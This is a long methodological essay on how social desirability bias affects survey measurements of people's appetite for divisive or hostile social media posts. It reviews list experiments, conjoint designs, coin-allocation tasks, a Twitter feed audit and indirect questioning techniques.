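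Comparing a list experiment with a direct question also misses bias that comes from self-image, because the list hides the answer from everyone except the respondent. Someone who won't admit even to themselves that they enjoy political insults will leave that item out of the count and also deny it when asked directly, so the two errors cancel when researchers subtract one estimate from the other. This is a serious gap for research on feeds, since self-image is one of the likelier reasons to misreport in an anonymous survey.

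Individual studies of other topics also give mixed results. In *Do survey estimates of the public's compliance with COVID-19 regulations ...*, Larsen, Nyrup and Petersen (2020) used a list experiment and found no sign that people exaggerated how well they followed the rules. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) reports that people did misstate their attitudes to transgender people. According to the paper, other surveys probably have at least this much misreporting, because most of them offer less privacy and anonymity.

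### Answering with and without an interviewer

Researchers can also vary how private the survey is, most simply by removing the interviewer. According to Magalhães and Aarslew (2025), in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, the most robust finding of the meta-analyses in this field is that people give fewer socially approved answers and more disapproved ones when they fill in a survey themselves.

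The bias can be small. In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, described by Bursztyn and colleagues, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web survey and checked their answers against the electoral register. False claims to have voted came to 4.2 per cent by telephone and 2.8 per cent on the web, while false denials were 0.3 per cent in both. The interviewer thus added 1.4 points, a third of the false claims made by telephone.

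The evidence is mixed on whether people answer more candidly on a computer than on paper. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* combines studies of personality, mental health and social desirability that compared the two, and finds an average difference of 0.01, which is practically zero. But in comparisons of sensitive behaviour, people admitted to more of it on a computer, especially when it was highly sensitive. Moving a paper form online may therefore make answers somewhat more candid, at least on the most sensitive questions.

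Magalhães and Aarslew used the pandemic to test whether people exaggerate their support for democracy. Between two rounds of the European Social Survey, 6 of 24 countries switched from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people filled in themselves. If respondents had been exaggerating to interviewers, support should have fallen in those six countries compared with the other 18. Seven of the eight measures did fall, but only one came close to statistical significance after the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The eighth, the importance of living in a democracy, moved slightly the other way. Surveys in Great Britain and Finland that used both methods at the same time also found only small and inconsistent differences.

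The exception was the importance respondents gave to protecting minority rights, which fell by 0.79 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Magalhães and Aarslew also checked that the switch had made people more candid by looking at attitudes to immigration, which changed as expected. So the answers that changed when the interviewer left were about minorities and immigrants, which are closer to the subject of hostile posts than support for democracy is.

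This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero figures for prejudice from list experiments. The surveys behind those figures may already have given people a fair amount of privacy, which could explain the difference. Blair and colleagues could not test this, because studies of the same topic tended to use the same kind of survey. For a researcher who asks about feeds in an anonymous online form, the two findings lead to a similar expectation, since there is no interviewer to remove and any remaining bias is the kind that persists in private.

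### Making respondents feel observed

Bischof, Allinger and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method ...*, ran an online survey of 5,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Denmark. At the start, they tried to make randomly chosen respondents feel that someone was observing their answers. This method is attractive in principle because random assignment means that any difference in the answers must come from the treatment. Researchers can also ask respondents whether they felt observed, and can measure the effect on every later question.

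The method did not work as a measure of bias. Some treatments repeatedly failed to convince people that anyone was observing them. Others did convince them, but the answers stayed the same, even on questions the researchers were sure suffered from social desirability bias. The researchers concluded that the method was much too risky to use.

The paper's versions interpret this result differently. *Can Social Desirability Be Manipulated in Online Surveys?*, which also includes a sample of students, likewise calls the method unreliable. The latest version, *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, concludes instead that researchers should worry less about the bias in online surveys.

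The lack of change in the answers is reassuring if they were unbiased to begin with, but if they were biased, it means the treatment is a poor detector of bias. The earlier versions refer to answers "known" to be affected, while the latest refers only to those most likely to be affected, which makes the reassuring interpretation easier to defend.

Even so, the experiments show only what happens when researchers add an observer. They are fairly good evidence that the thought of an unknown researcher reading the answers has little effect on most people. A stranger's disapproval has almost no consequences for an anonymous respondent, so one of the four conditions for a biased answer is missing. But people who shade their answers to protect their self-image would do so with or without an observer, so the experiments could not detect them. The results also don't apply to a public request on Threads,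 where the audience includes people the user knows.

### Choosing news in front of followers

The closest evidence on divisive material comes from an experiment in which participants' own followers were the audience. In *Social Influence and News Consumption*, Moehring and Molina (2023) recruited 3,757 American adults through Twitter advertisements. They showed each participant a summary of the news outlets they followed, including how far left or right those outlets leaned on average. They judged an outlet's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share it.

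A randomly chosen group then learned that they could enter a lottery for $100 or $200 by tweeting their summary. The others could enter by tweeting a link to the study, which disclosed nothing about them. Before anyone tweeted, all participants could change the outlets they followed. They saw three liberal and three conservative suggested outlets and were told how each would shift their average.

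In the group with nothing to disclose, 34 per cent made at least one change. The prospect of an audience increased this by about a fifth, to roughly 41 per cent. Among people who already followed some news, it also made a shift towards the political centre 7.7 percentage points more likely, a 41 per cent increase over the group with nothing to disclose. Many were still reluctant to publish their summaries. Of the people with an incentive to tweet their summary, 10.5 per cent did so, compared with 16.6 per cent of the others, who could win the same prize by tweeting the link.

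On average, people did not try to look loyal to their own side, the way someone might when filling in a survey next to a partisan friend. Those who already followed news outlets moved towards the centre, even when this took them away from what their followers read. Those who followed none at the start tended to move towards their followers, but usually only a little. In a separate part of the experiment, Moehring and Molina told some participants what their followers read, which changed their beliefs about their followers but not their own choices. The effect therefore came from being seen rather than from imitation.

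The experiment is good evidence that Americans on Twitter expect a balanced selection of news to look better than a partisan one. Survey respondents who expect the same might understate their interest in partisan posts. But the 7.7 points measure changes in what people followed, not false answers, so they are not an estimate of survey bias.

The changes also lasted for months, and the people who expected to disclose their summary went on to like and retweet news outlets more often. If they had changed their selection only for show, they could have reversed it the next day. Unlike a polite survey answer, the new selection affected what they read. Some may have kept the new outlets because they liked them, or because they had wanted a more balanced selection all along and needed a push.

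The participants were older, whiter, more educated and more often male than American adults overall. The study also measured how partisan an outlet's audience was rather than how hostile its posts were, and the two don't always match.

### Tests with hateful and offensive material

No published list experiment appears to have measured whether people want hateful, hyperpartisan or toxic posts in their feeds. *The Effect of Hate Speech Regulation on Preference Falsification* by Traunmüller, Munzert and colleagues (2020) is the closest, but it measured opinions, using representative online samples in the United States and Germany. Each respondent received two lists, one of which included a sensitive statement, and later openly gave an opinion on that statement.

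One of the statements was a slogan calling for Muslims to leave the country, taken from a case in which a court had convicted someone of hate speech. Even so, respondents did not seem to find the slogan particularly sensitive. This fits the small biases that Blair and colleagues found for prejudice.

The other statement was that people should be allowed to express unpopular opinions in public, even if these deeply offend others. This time people did hide their views. In both countries, more of them favoured restricting offensive speech than would say so openly. When the researchers reminded people of hate speech laws, respondents in Germany, which has such laws, became more open about wanting limits, but Americans did not.

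Social pressure can therefore bias answers to similar questions in opposite directions. Respondents may say yes too often when asked "Should people be allowed to post offensive opinions?", because free speech is a respected principle, and no too often when asked "Do you want to see offensive opinions?" A platform that relied on both answers could be too reluctant to remove such posts and underestimate how many people want to read them.

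Agreeing with a hateful slogan is also different from wanting to read it, since someone may reject the slogan and still enjoy the argument underneath, or agree with it and find such posts tedious.

### From prejudice and voting to feeds

Of the topics researchers have studied, prejudice is probably the best guide to divisive content. Both involve hostility towards a group, and people who answer honestly about either probably risk embarrassment and loss of self-respect. Contempt for the other party is arguably more acceptable than racism, so people should have less reason to hide a taste for it. If list experiments find little average bias in answers about race, a large bias in answers about political insults would be surprising, at least in a survey without an interviewer.

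Voting is a weaker comparison because it is a civic duty, and people have no comparable duty when it comes to their feeds. It is also something a person either did or did not do, and people can misremember it. The figures for authoritarian regimes are even less relevant, except where a government punishes people for what they read.

A reasonable starting guess for the bias in an anonymous online survey is −3.5 points. If half the population wanted some divisive content, the survey would find 46.5 per cent, and about one in fourteen of the people who wanted it would have denied it. With a bias as large as the one for vote selling, the survey would find 41.6 per cent, and about one in six would have denied it. A bias of 10 points is still possible, since it lies just inside the range that should contain half of all biases of this kind. Any error from self-image would add to these figures, because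 the list experiments behind them cannot detect it.

These estimates also measure only whether people will admit to something they recognise in themselves. Nearly everyone knows whether they sold their vote, but people can enjoy hostile posts without thinking of them as divisive. A list experiment with the item "I like to see divisive posts" would miss these people, as would a direct question with the same wording.

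## Tasks that never name the category

To find out whether people enjoy divisive posts, a researcher can show them posts without labels and classify the posts separately. Someone can then choose a clip mocking a senator over a recipe without having to say "I like divisive content". The method also counts people who enjoy such clips but don't think of them as divisive.

Unlike in a list experiment, the researcher can see every answer, but no single answer reveals much, because a person may have picked a clip for its topic or because a friend shared it. Respondents who can't tell what the study is about also can't tell which answer would earn approval, and Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias requires such a belief. Self-image should also matter less, because people can pick a post that made them laugh without admitting anything, even to themselves.

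### Ten coins for eight posts

Kim and colleagues used an unlabelled task in the survey before their persona interviews. In October and December 2024 they recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to react instinctively. The researchers chose a minute because an earlier study had found that Facebook users view three posts in 20 seconds, or eight in about 53. They measured revealed preference by counting how many times each person engaged with the posts.

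Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they would like similar content in their ideal feed. They had to spend all ten. Economists use budgets like this to find out how people value competing options, since giving more to one means giving less to another. All the posts were real ones from Facebook:

| Low quality | High quality |
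|---|---|
| One post from an outlet that the rating company NewsGuard scores below 60 out of 100, such as Breitbart or Daily Kos | One post from an outlet that scores 60 or more, such as the *New York Times* or Fox News |
| One post from a source of misinformation or conspiracy theories | One post from a fact-checking organisation |
| One hyperpartisan post favouring the Democrats and one favouring the Republicans | Two non-political science posts |

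Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more. These results come from the 20 people whose interviews Kim and colleagues analysed. The researchers wanted to ask people about the gap between their coins and their behaviour, so they deliberately excluded anyone who didn't have one. The comparison therefore can't show how common the gap is among young adults.

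Of the 48 people who started the survey, 38 agreed to take part, passed the attention check and used social media for news. Thirty-four of those 38 (89 per cent) had a gap, but the figure is not striking because the definition of a gap was not demanding.

### What one coin means

Kim and colleagues recorded a gap when someone engaged with a type of low-quality content but gave it one coin or less. They took this allocation, at most a tenth of the ideal feed, to mean that the person wanted to avoid the content. But a person with no preference who divided the ten coins as evenly as possible among the eight posts would give two posts two coins each and the other six one coin each. At least two of the four low-quality types would then get one coin, and engaging with any of these would count as a gap.

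Suppose that this indifferent person also reacts to posts at random. If they engage with one post, there is a one-in-two chance that it is low-quality and a three-in-four chance that its type received only one coin, so the chance of a recorded gap is 37.5 per cent. It rises quickly with more activity:

| Posts the person engages with | Chance of a recorded gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 per cent |
| 2 | 64 per cent |
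| 3 | 81 per cent |
| 4 | 91 per cent |

Someone who likes every type equally and reacts to half the feed would thus show a gap about as often as the study's participants did, so a gap is weak evidence that a particular person was trying to avoid anything. The participants did have preferences, though, since their coins clearly favoured the high-quality posts.

The two tasks also impose different limits. A person can engage with all eight posts but can't give many coins to all eight. Anyone who engaged with all of them would be recorded as having a gap unless they gave at least two coins to each low-quality type, which would use eight of their ten coins. A larger budget would help. With 80 coins, an even split is ten each, so a researcher could reasonably say that someone who gives a type only one or two coins wants to see little of it.

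The rule could be read more strictly, because the paper at one point describes the category that people wanted to avoid as low-quality news in general. If the one-coin limit applied to all four low-quality posts together, an indifferent person would give them about five coins and so would not risk being recorded as avoiding them. But the paper also says that the coins on a post measure the preference for "that specific content type", which suggests that the limit applied to each type separately.

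Kim and colleagues checked whether the coins reflected people's values. They ranked the types of content by the coins each participant had given them, and found that this ranking was closer to the feed the participant later curated than to a feed ordered by engagement. They also asked 14 of the 20 participants how they had decided. The answers were consistently about values, but they were given to an interviewer, the kind of audience that draws respectable answers. One participant, who had given coins to "science ones or mainstream news", had clearly noticed the categories without anyone naming them.

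None of this measures divisiveness directly. Only two of the eight posts were hyperpartisan, and a partisan page can praise its own side without attacking the other. The main comparison also combines these two posts with the conspiracy post and the one from an unreliable outlet. A Democrat who gives three coins to the pro-Democrat post and none to the other three low-quality posts therefore seems to want less low-quality news than someone who splits the coins evenly across all eight posts. Yet this Democrat gave their own side's partisan post more than twice the average number of coins.

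### Rating posts from one's own feed

A simpler method is to ask people about posts one at a time. Platforms already do this with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms have built models to predict the answers and use these predictions in ranking. They also agreed that ranking this way can make users more likely to stay.

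In their Twitter audit, which appeared in final form in March 2025, Milli and colleagues asked people about tweets from their own feeds. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week. They installed a browser extension that collected the tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them, and covered the page meanwhile so they couldn't read the tweets in advance. They then answered questions about these tweets and the most recent ones from accounts they followed, mixed in random order. Some people took part more than once, so the 806 participants completed 1,730 surveys.

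For every tweet, respondents judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made them feel about people on each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them "tweets like" this author's.

| | Yes | Indifferent | No |
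|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, Twitter's algorithm | 65 per cent | 22 per cent | 13 per cent |
| All tweets, most recent first | 63 per cent | 24 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Political tweets, Twitter's algorithm | 56 per cent | 22 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Political tweets, most recent first | 60 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 per cent |

Respondents rejected more of the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, but they still wanted to see more tweets like most of these. Someone who had read only the finding that Americans think divisive content should not go viral would probably have expected more rejections.

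The order of the questions could have made these answers less candid. The last question doesn't mention hostility, but respondents had just been asked about it, so someone who wanted more tweets insulting the other party had to call a tweet hostile and, moments later, say they wanted others like it. In Stocké's study of attitudes to foreigners, people who first rated how embarrassing the opinions were gave more positive answers to some of the questions. The audit may therefore underestimate how many hostile tweets people want, even though it never asked about them as a category.

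Researchers could avoid this by asking people what they want before asking them to judge the tweet, or by having someone else judge it. Milli and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the tweets. GPT-4 has its own biases, and it was given only the text, so it could have missed an insult in a picture. But its labels led to the same conclusions, so respondents probably don't need to label the posts themselves.

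The question also doesn't define "tweets like" this one. A person who says yes to an angry tweet about hospital bills may want more anger, more about hospital bills, or more from that author. The coin task's phrase "similar content" is ambiguous in the same way. Avoiding a loaded word makes the answer harder to interpret. A researcher needs many posts that combine the same tone with different topics to work out which feature people want.

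The sample was younger than Twitter's users overall and more likely to identify as Democrats. In the audit, 53 per cent of participants were aged 18 to 34 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 and 43 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 national election study. Participants also judged about twenty tweets in a row, and some may have grown tired and answered carelessly. The researchers removed those who failed attention checks, but acknowledge that they can't rule out careless answers.

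### Reranking by what people asked for

Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets people said they wanted. These feeds were less hostile than Twitter's, mainly because they contained fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side. They were also less partisan because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. The researchers warn that ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce people's existing beliefs more than ranking by engagement does. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of feed in how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

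This echo-chamber effect suggests that respondents in the audit weren't answering mainly to impress anyone. In Moehring and Molina's experiment, Twitter users moved towards a more balanced selection of news when they expected their followers to see it, so balance apparently looks good. Respondents who wanted to look good in the audit could have asked for more tweets from their opponents, but they asked for fewer.

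Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by what people said they wanted would have reduced favouritism towards their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be more deliberate, while racial and religious favouritism may depend more on quick reactions. Social desirability bias could produce the same contrast. If people are comfortable saying they don't want to hear from the other party but would be ashamed to say the same about another race, their stated preferences will look partisan but not racist, whatever they feel. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

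The three possible answers were also too coarse to rank the tweets people liked. Respondents said yes to about 13 out of 20 tweets, but the new feed had room for only ten, so the selection among the wanted tweets was random. In a second version, the researchers subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to its author's political opponents. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted still ranked above a civil one that left them indifferent, but below a civil one they wanted. Attacks on the reader's opponents fell from 33 to 17 per cent of the political tweets, and the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well.

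So people said yes to many hostile tweets, but they also said yes to enough civil ones to replace about half of the hostile ones. Their answers don't show whether they would have minded the exchange. A coin task with the same tweets could have shown this, because people who especially enjoyed the attacks could have given those tweets more coins.

The small pool of tweets limits what the simulation can show about echo chambers. Respondents could choose from only about twenty tweets, and about half were there because Twitter's algorithm predicted that people would engage with them. Some respondents might have welcomed courteous arguments from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

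### Posts that label themselves

Leaving out the word "divisive" doesn't help much if respondents can infer the category themselves. Most American adults who see a post from Breitbart next to one from the journal *Nature* can guess which choice is more respectable. Participants interviewed by Kim and colleagues relied on what they already knew about outlets, and one ranked a fact-checker highly because it "is known to be very reputable". A person who recognises the outlets in the coin task could use the same knowledge to give a socially acceptable answer.

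Researchers could measure how much an outlet's name matters by showing the same post under different names to different people. This is better than removing the names, because people can have good reasons for wanting posts from a source they trust, and posts in a real feed show their source. Researchers can't do the same with an insult, because the insult is what makes the post hostile. The most they can do is include posts that vary in many other ways, so that hostility isn't the obvious subject of the study. It would still be obvious if every second post attacked someone. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that methods meant to reduce social desirability bias can backfire by making a topic seem more sensitive.

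An experiment by Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) shows that mentioning the category can change how people see the posts. Everyone rated identical posts from a fictional platform, but only half of the respondents could choose to filter out toxic political content. Those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people did who had not been offered it, perhaps because people who have just asked for protection from toxic posts look harder for signs of toxicity.

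The experiment measured how hostile the posts seemed rather than whether people wanted them, so it doesn't test social desirability bias. But if a label makes the same post seem more hostile, it could also change whether people want it. A study comparing labelled with unlabelled posts would then need to check whether the label made people less candid or changed their opinion of the posts. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues made this comparison, so neither can say how much leaving the category unnamed affected their respondents' answers.

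In a follow-up experiment, Alqabandi and colleagues found that people who saw only positive content gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw both positive and negative content. A sarcastic remark may seem ruder among holiday photographs than among insults. This complicates the advice to hide a few hostile posts among many pleasant ones. Doing so will make respondents less likely to guess the study's purpose, but it may also make the hostile posts stand out more.

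### Varying many attributes at once

A conjoint design is a more systematic way of hiding the attribute that interests the researcher. Respondents choose repeatedly between two profiles, such as two election candidates, that differ at random in several ways. Because the attributes vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the choice. In a study of feeds, the profiles could be posts that differ in topic, length, source and tone. If respondents chose the hostile post in 40 per cent of the pairs in which the other was civil, they would on average be leaning slightly against hostility.

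The design could make people more candid for two reasons. Because so much varies between the posts, respondents may not notice that the researcher is studying tone. Those who pick the hostile post can also tell themselves, or anyone who asks, that they chose it for the topic.

In *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022) wrote that researchers had relied on these advantages with little direct evidence. They compared the usual conjoint design with one in which the two profiles differed only in the sensitive attribute, and concluded that the usual design does reduce the bias.

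A comparison like this is hard to interpret. Suppose that people choose the hostile post 25 per cent of the time when only tone differs, and 40 per cent of the time when everything does. They may be more candid in the second case, or they may dislike hostility just as much but sometimes find that other attributes, such as an interesting topic, outweigh it. A researcher has to separate these explanations, for instance by measuring how much extra attention a harmless attribute receives when it is the only one that varies.

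Random error can also be mistaken for candour. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues point out in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* that much of the variation in conjoint answers is noise that biases the estimates. If respondents prefer the hostile post 30 per cent of the time but accidentally give the wrong answer in one case out of five, they will choose it 38 per cent of the time. A complicated task that made respondents more careless would therefore seem to make them more candid about liking hostile posts.

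In the largest test in this section, *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments* (Dahl, 2018), 7,059 respondents across two studies chose between political candidates. Dahl randomly assigned them to three types of conjoint design, which differed in how noticeable the sensitive attributes were and how easily people could justify an unacceptable choice. The design affected what respondents thought the study was about, but Dahl detected no difference in their preferences. He advises researchers not to compromise on their choice of design to avoid social desirability bias.

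This result is particularly useful because it checks whether hiding the study's purpose changed people's guesses about it. It did, yet their choices stayed the same. Perhaps they had been candid all along, as the small average biases in list experiments suggest, or perhaps those who wanted to look good could do so without knowing what the study was about. Together with the findings of Horiuchi and colleagues, this result suggests that a conjoint design may help on some topics but that researchers shouldn't count on it.

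A related method is the factorial survey, in which people judge descriptions of people or situations whose details vary. Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, tested whether varying the sensitive detail only between respondents reduces social desirability bias. Each respondent sees just one version of the detail, so nobody can notice it changing between descriptions. With this design, respondents who belonged to no religious denomination favoured their own group. Walzenbach found no clear evidence that the design's effect depended on education, but considers the design a suitable way to reduce the bias.

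In a study of feeds, this would mean showing some people only hostile posts and others only civil ones, then comparing how many each group wanted. Respondents couldn't see that tone was what was being compared. But the follow-up by Alqabandi and colleagues suggests that people judge a post partly by what surrounds it, so the two groups would be using different standards. People who see only hostile posts might get used to them and reject fewer than they would in a mixed feed.

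Conjoint studies usually present profiles as a table with one attribute in each row, which works well for a candidate's age or occupation. For posts in a feed, the table would need a row such as "Tone: hostile", which names the category that the task is meant to leave unnamed. Researchers would have to write complete posts instead, with a civil and a hostile version of each argument. But it is hard to change the tone of a political argument without also changing how funny, confident or persuasive it is, so a respondent may prefer the hostile version because it seems better written.

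## Asking what other people want

An indirect question asks what somebody else wants, whereas even an unlabelled task asks people to choose for themselves. For instance, a survey might ask, "How much divisive content does the typical user want?" Respondents can answer "plenty" without admitting to wanting it themselves. Researchers who use such questions to learn about the respondent assume that people project their own wishes onto others, including wishes they wouldn't admit to.

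### The woman who bought instant coffee

The psychologist Mason Haire brought this idea into market research in 1950. Anderson (1975) recounts in *List Valence and Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique* that Haire asked people who didn't use Nescafé instant coffee what they disliked about it, and most said the flavour. He suspected this was just a convenient answer, so he gave two groups of 50 married women a shopping list and asked them to describe the personality and character of the woman who had bought the groceries.

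Both lists included hamburger, bread, carrots, baking powder, tinned peaches and potatoes. The only difference was that one list had Nescafé and the other had Maxwell House ground coffee. Neither group knew there was another list.

| How respondents described the shopper | Maxwell House list (per cent) | Nescafé list (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 4 | 48 |
| Poor planner | 12 | 48 |
| Thrifty | 16 | 4 |
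| Spendthrift | 0 | 12 |
| Good wife | 16 | 4 |
| Not a good wife | 0 | 16 |

Haire thought instant coffee made its buyer look bad because it saved labour. In his view, a person who has to make sense of an ambiguous picture "projects part of himself into it", so the descriptions revealed motives that the direct question had missed.

The coffee changed respondents' impression of the shopper, but their descriptions alone don't show that they were projecting. A woman who saw nothing wrong with instant coffee could still have known that other people thought its users lazy. In 1957 Westfall, Boyd and Campbell got broadly similar results with a more direct and structured method. They gave housewives 19 descriptions, such as "the poorest cook you know", and asked whether the woman described in each probably used instant or regular coffee. If people will say such things openly, Haire's respondents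 may have been repeating a stereotype rather than projecting.

The stereotype later faded. Webster and von Pechmann repeated the study as closely as they could in 1968 and found no significant differences between the two shoppers. Arndt found a difference on only one of 19 characteristics in Norway in 1971. All three researchers attributed this to the growing acceptance of convenience food, which would have changed people's own views and their beliefs about other people's at the same time.

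The rest of the shopping list also affected the answers. In a second experiment, 11 per cent of respondents called the Maxwell House buyer lazy and 62 per cent called the Nescafé buyer lazy. When Haire added a blueberry pie mix to both lists, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. He concluded that the pie mix had made the two women almost indistinguishable, although with only 20 respondents per list he could hardly have detected a difference of that size. Anderson points out that the Nescafé buyer seemed less lazy once she had bought a second labour-saving product, which Haire's explanation doesn't predict.

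Anderson (1978) then tested 60 married women with lists of more and less desirable foods. The choice of list changed the effect of the test product on three of eight ratings. *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques* concludes that the technique may not be a valid way to learn what people associate with a product. A researcher who asked what sort of person follows a hostile political account would have the same problem, because the answers would depend on what else that person followed.

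People may project more when a projective task is more ambiguous, but a task that is too abstract may reveal little about the researcher's question (France, 2024, *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques*).

### Fisher's check with neutral questions

Most indirect survey questions now keep the wording and answer scale of a direct question but replace "you" with "a typical person". In *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, Fisher (1993) compared these questions with direct ones in three studies, using several product categories and wordings. Indirect questioning changed the answers on matters subject to social influence but had no significant effect on socially neutral ones.

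Neutral questions help show whether embarrassment explains the gap between what people say they want and what they say others want. If people were just more careless when answering for someone else, or used the scale differently, their answers should change on every question. For example, a survey about feeds could ask about both hostile posts and video length. If respondents said the typical user wanted more hostile posts and longer videos than they themselves did, embarrassment would be a poor explanation for the gap.

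But the check can't rule out a sincere belief that other people are worse. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood warns in Ag Proud's *How do consumers perceive animal welfare* that survey respondents consider themselves morally above average. Someone who thinks this way will honestly say that other people want more political insults, but will have no reason to say that others want longer videos. This would produce the pattern Fisher found even if nobody was hiding their own preferences.

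Fisher's respondents also attributed an undesirable trait to a group they didn't belong to, but not to their own group. Fisher takes this as support for projection, and the result does fit, since attributing the trait to their own group would reflect badly on them. But people also think badly of other groups for reasons unrelated to their own hidden preferences. A Democrat who says that Republicans love hostile posts may secretly like such posts, or may just have a low opinion of Republicans.

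In a 1998 paper, Fisher and Gerard Tellis asked whether indirect questioning was worse than the bias it is meant to remove. It could be, because an answer about "the typical user" may be entirely about other people, while even a polite answer to a direct question is about the respondent.

### Responsible consumers and typical ones

*The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’* (2021) reports two German experiments that tested whether people asked about others project their own views or predict what others think. In one, 306 participants with an average age of 25 looked at an Amazon-style page for a product with a large carbon footprint. Half then said how far they agreed with statements about buying it, and the other half said how far "a typical German consumer" would agree.

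On a scale from 1 to 7, people's own intention to buy the product averaged 3.13 and the intention they attributed to the typical consumer averaged 5.01, so the average answer changed from "probably not" to "probably". As in Fisher's studies, the form of the question made no significant difference to neutral judgements, such as how comfortable the product would be.

To test for projection, the researchers asked everyone directly whether their own friends and family expected them to shop responsibly. They reasoned that these expectations should be related to a person's own sense of moral obligation, but not to a guess about the typical German consumer's. They were related to both, with a correlation of 0.33 when people described their own sense of obligation and 0.25 when they described the typical consumer's. The difference was not significant. For the intention to buy, the correlations were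 0.19 and 0.17.

This is weaker evidence of projection than it seems, because people also learn about others from their friends and family. Someone whose relatives all care about carbon footprints may well conclude that Germans in general do, without drawing on their own views. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a sizeable difference between the correlations.

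Even if the correlations were identical, the gap between the averages could come from beliefs about other people. Suppose every participant guessed the typical consumer's intention to buy the product by taking their own honest intention and adding two points, because they thought other people cared less about the climate. The correlations would stay the same, since adding a constant doesn't change them, but the two-point gap would come entirely from what participants believed about others. The typical German consumer is also not a student in their twenties, so even an accurate guess could differ from what these participants wanted for themselves.

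The other experiment included a better comparison. The researchers recruited 334 people online and kept 321. Participants saw a running shoe from an invented brand and a mock article about child labour in its factories. One group answered for themselves, one for a typical consumer, and one for themselves using a digital die. People in the third group told the truth if they threw a 1 to 4. If they threw a 5 or 6, they threw again and gave the answer set by the second throw, so no single answer revealed what the person thought.

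Answers about the typical consumer were close to those given with the die, and both were less virtuous than the direct answers on four of the five measures. The groups didn't differ on the fifth, awareness of the problem. The similarity to the die answers is the paper's best evidence that indirect questions reveal people's own views, because the group with the die was answering about itself. However, the die may not be a reliable standard. Bursztyn and colleagues find that methods of this kind often perform poorly when studies can check the answers against records, partly because they confuse people and make a topic seem more sensitive.

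### An answer with three ingredients

An answer about other people can be written as a weighted mix of the respondent's own view, their belief about others, and error:

A = wx + (1 − w)b + e

Here *x* is the respondent's own candid view, *b* is what they believe about others based on everything else they know, and *e* is error. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they project their own view onto others. At 1 they report only their own view, and at 0 their own view plays no part in their prediction.

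With a yes-or-no question, *w* can stand for the proportion of respondents who answer with their own view, while the rest answer from their beliefs about others. Let π* again be the true share of respondents who hold the view, and let β be the share of "yes" answers that beliefs alone would produce. If projection is equally common among people with and without the view, and the errors cancel out, the indirect question finds

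q = wπ* + (1 − w)β

The direct question finds π = π* + δ, where δ is the bias. Subtracting one from the other gives

q − π = (1 − w)(β − π*) − δ

Researchers who treat the gap between indirect and direct answers as a measure of bias assume that the term (1 − w)(β − π*) is zero. This is true only if *w* is 1, meaning everyone is purely projecting, or if β equals π*, meaning people's beliefs about others match the respondents' own true share. Otherwise, the gap combines dishonesty about oneself with error about other people.

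### Cheap meat and the average American

Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, asked American households whether low meat prices mattered more than the well-being of farm animals. Only 15.6 per cent said they personally thought so, but 67.5 per cent said the average American did. Drawing on earlier research on indirect questions, Lusk and Norwood conclude that people care much less about farm animals than they say.

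The gap is 51.9 percentage points. How much of it is bias depends on two quantities that the survey didn't measure:

| Share of respondents who project (*w*) | "Low prices" answers among the others (β) | True share who put low prices first | Bias in the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Irrelevant | 67.5 per cent | −51.9 points |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 55 per cent | −39.4 points |
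| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 35 per cent | −19.4 points |
| 25 per cent | 84.8 per cent | 15.6 per cent | 0 |
| 0 | 67.5 per cent | Unknown | Unknown |

All five rows fit the published figures equally well. In the fourth row, everyone told the truth about themselves and most people had a low opinion of their compatriots. This is possible only if no more than about 39 per cent of respondents projected. If more did, and all the direct answers were true, the indirect figure would have been below 67.5 per cent even if everybody else had said that the average American put low prices first.

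It's also hard for respondents to be "right about others" here, because the question was about the average American rather than a percentage of Americans. Suppose 55 per cent of the country puts low prices first, and everyone knows it. Every respondent could then reasonably say that the average American puts low prices first, and the result would be 100 per cent. If the true figure were 45 per cent, the result would be zero. Asking "What percentage of Americans think this?" would avoid that problem, although people could still guess wrongly.

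A bias of 51.9 points would be extraordinary, about twice the most severe underreporting we would normally expect from the list experiments collected by Blair and colleagues. Some bias is still likely. In *Behind the veil*, Lai, Boaitey and Minegishi (2022) used list experiments on farm animal welfare and found that conventional questions consistently overstated public support. A list experiment doesn't depend on what people think of their neighbours, so this is better evidence of misreporting than the gap between the two answers.

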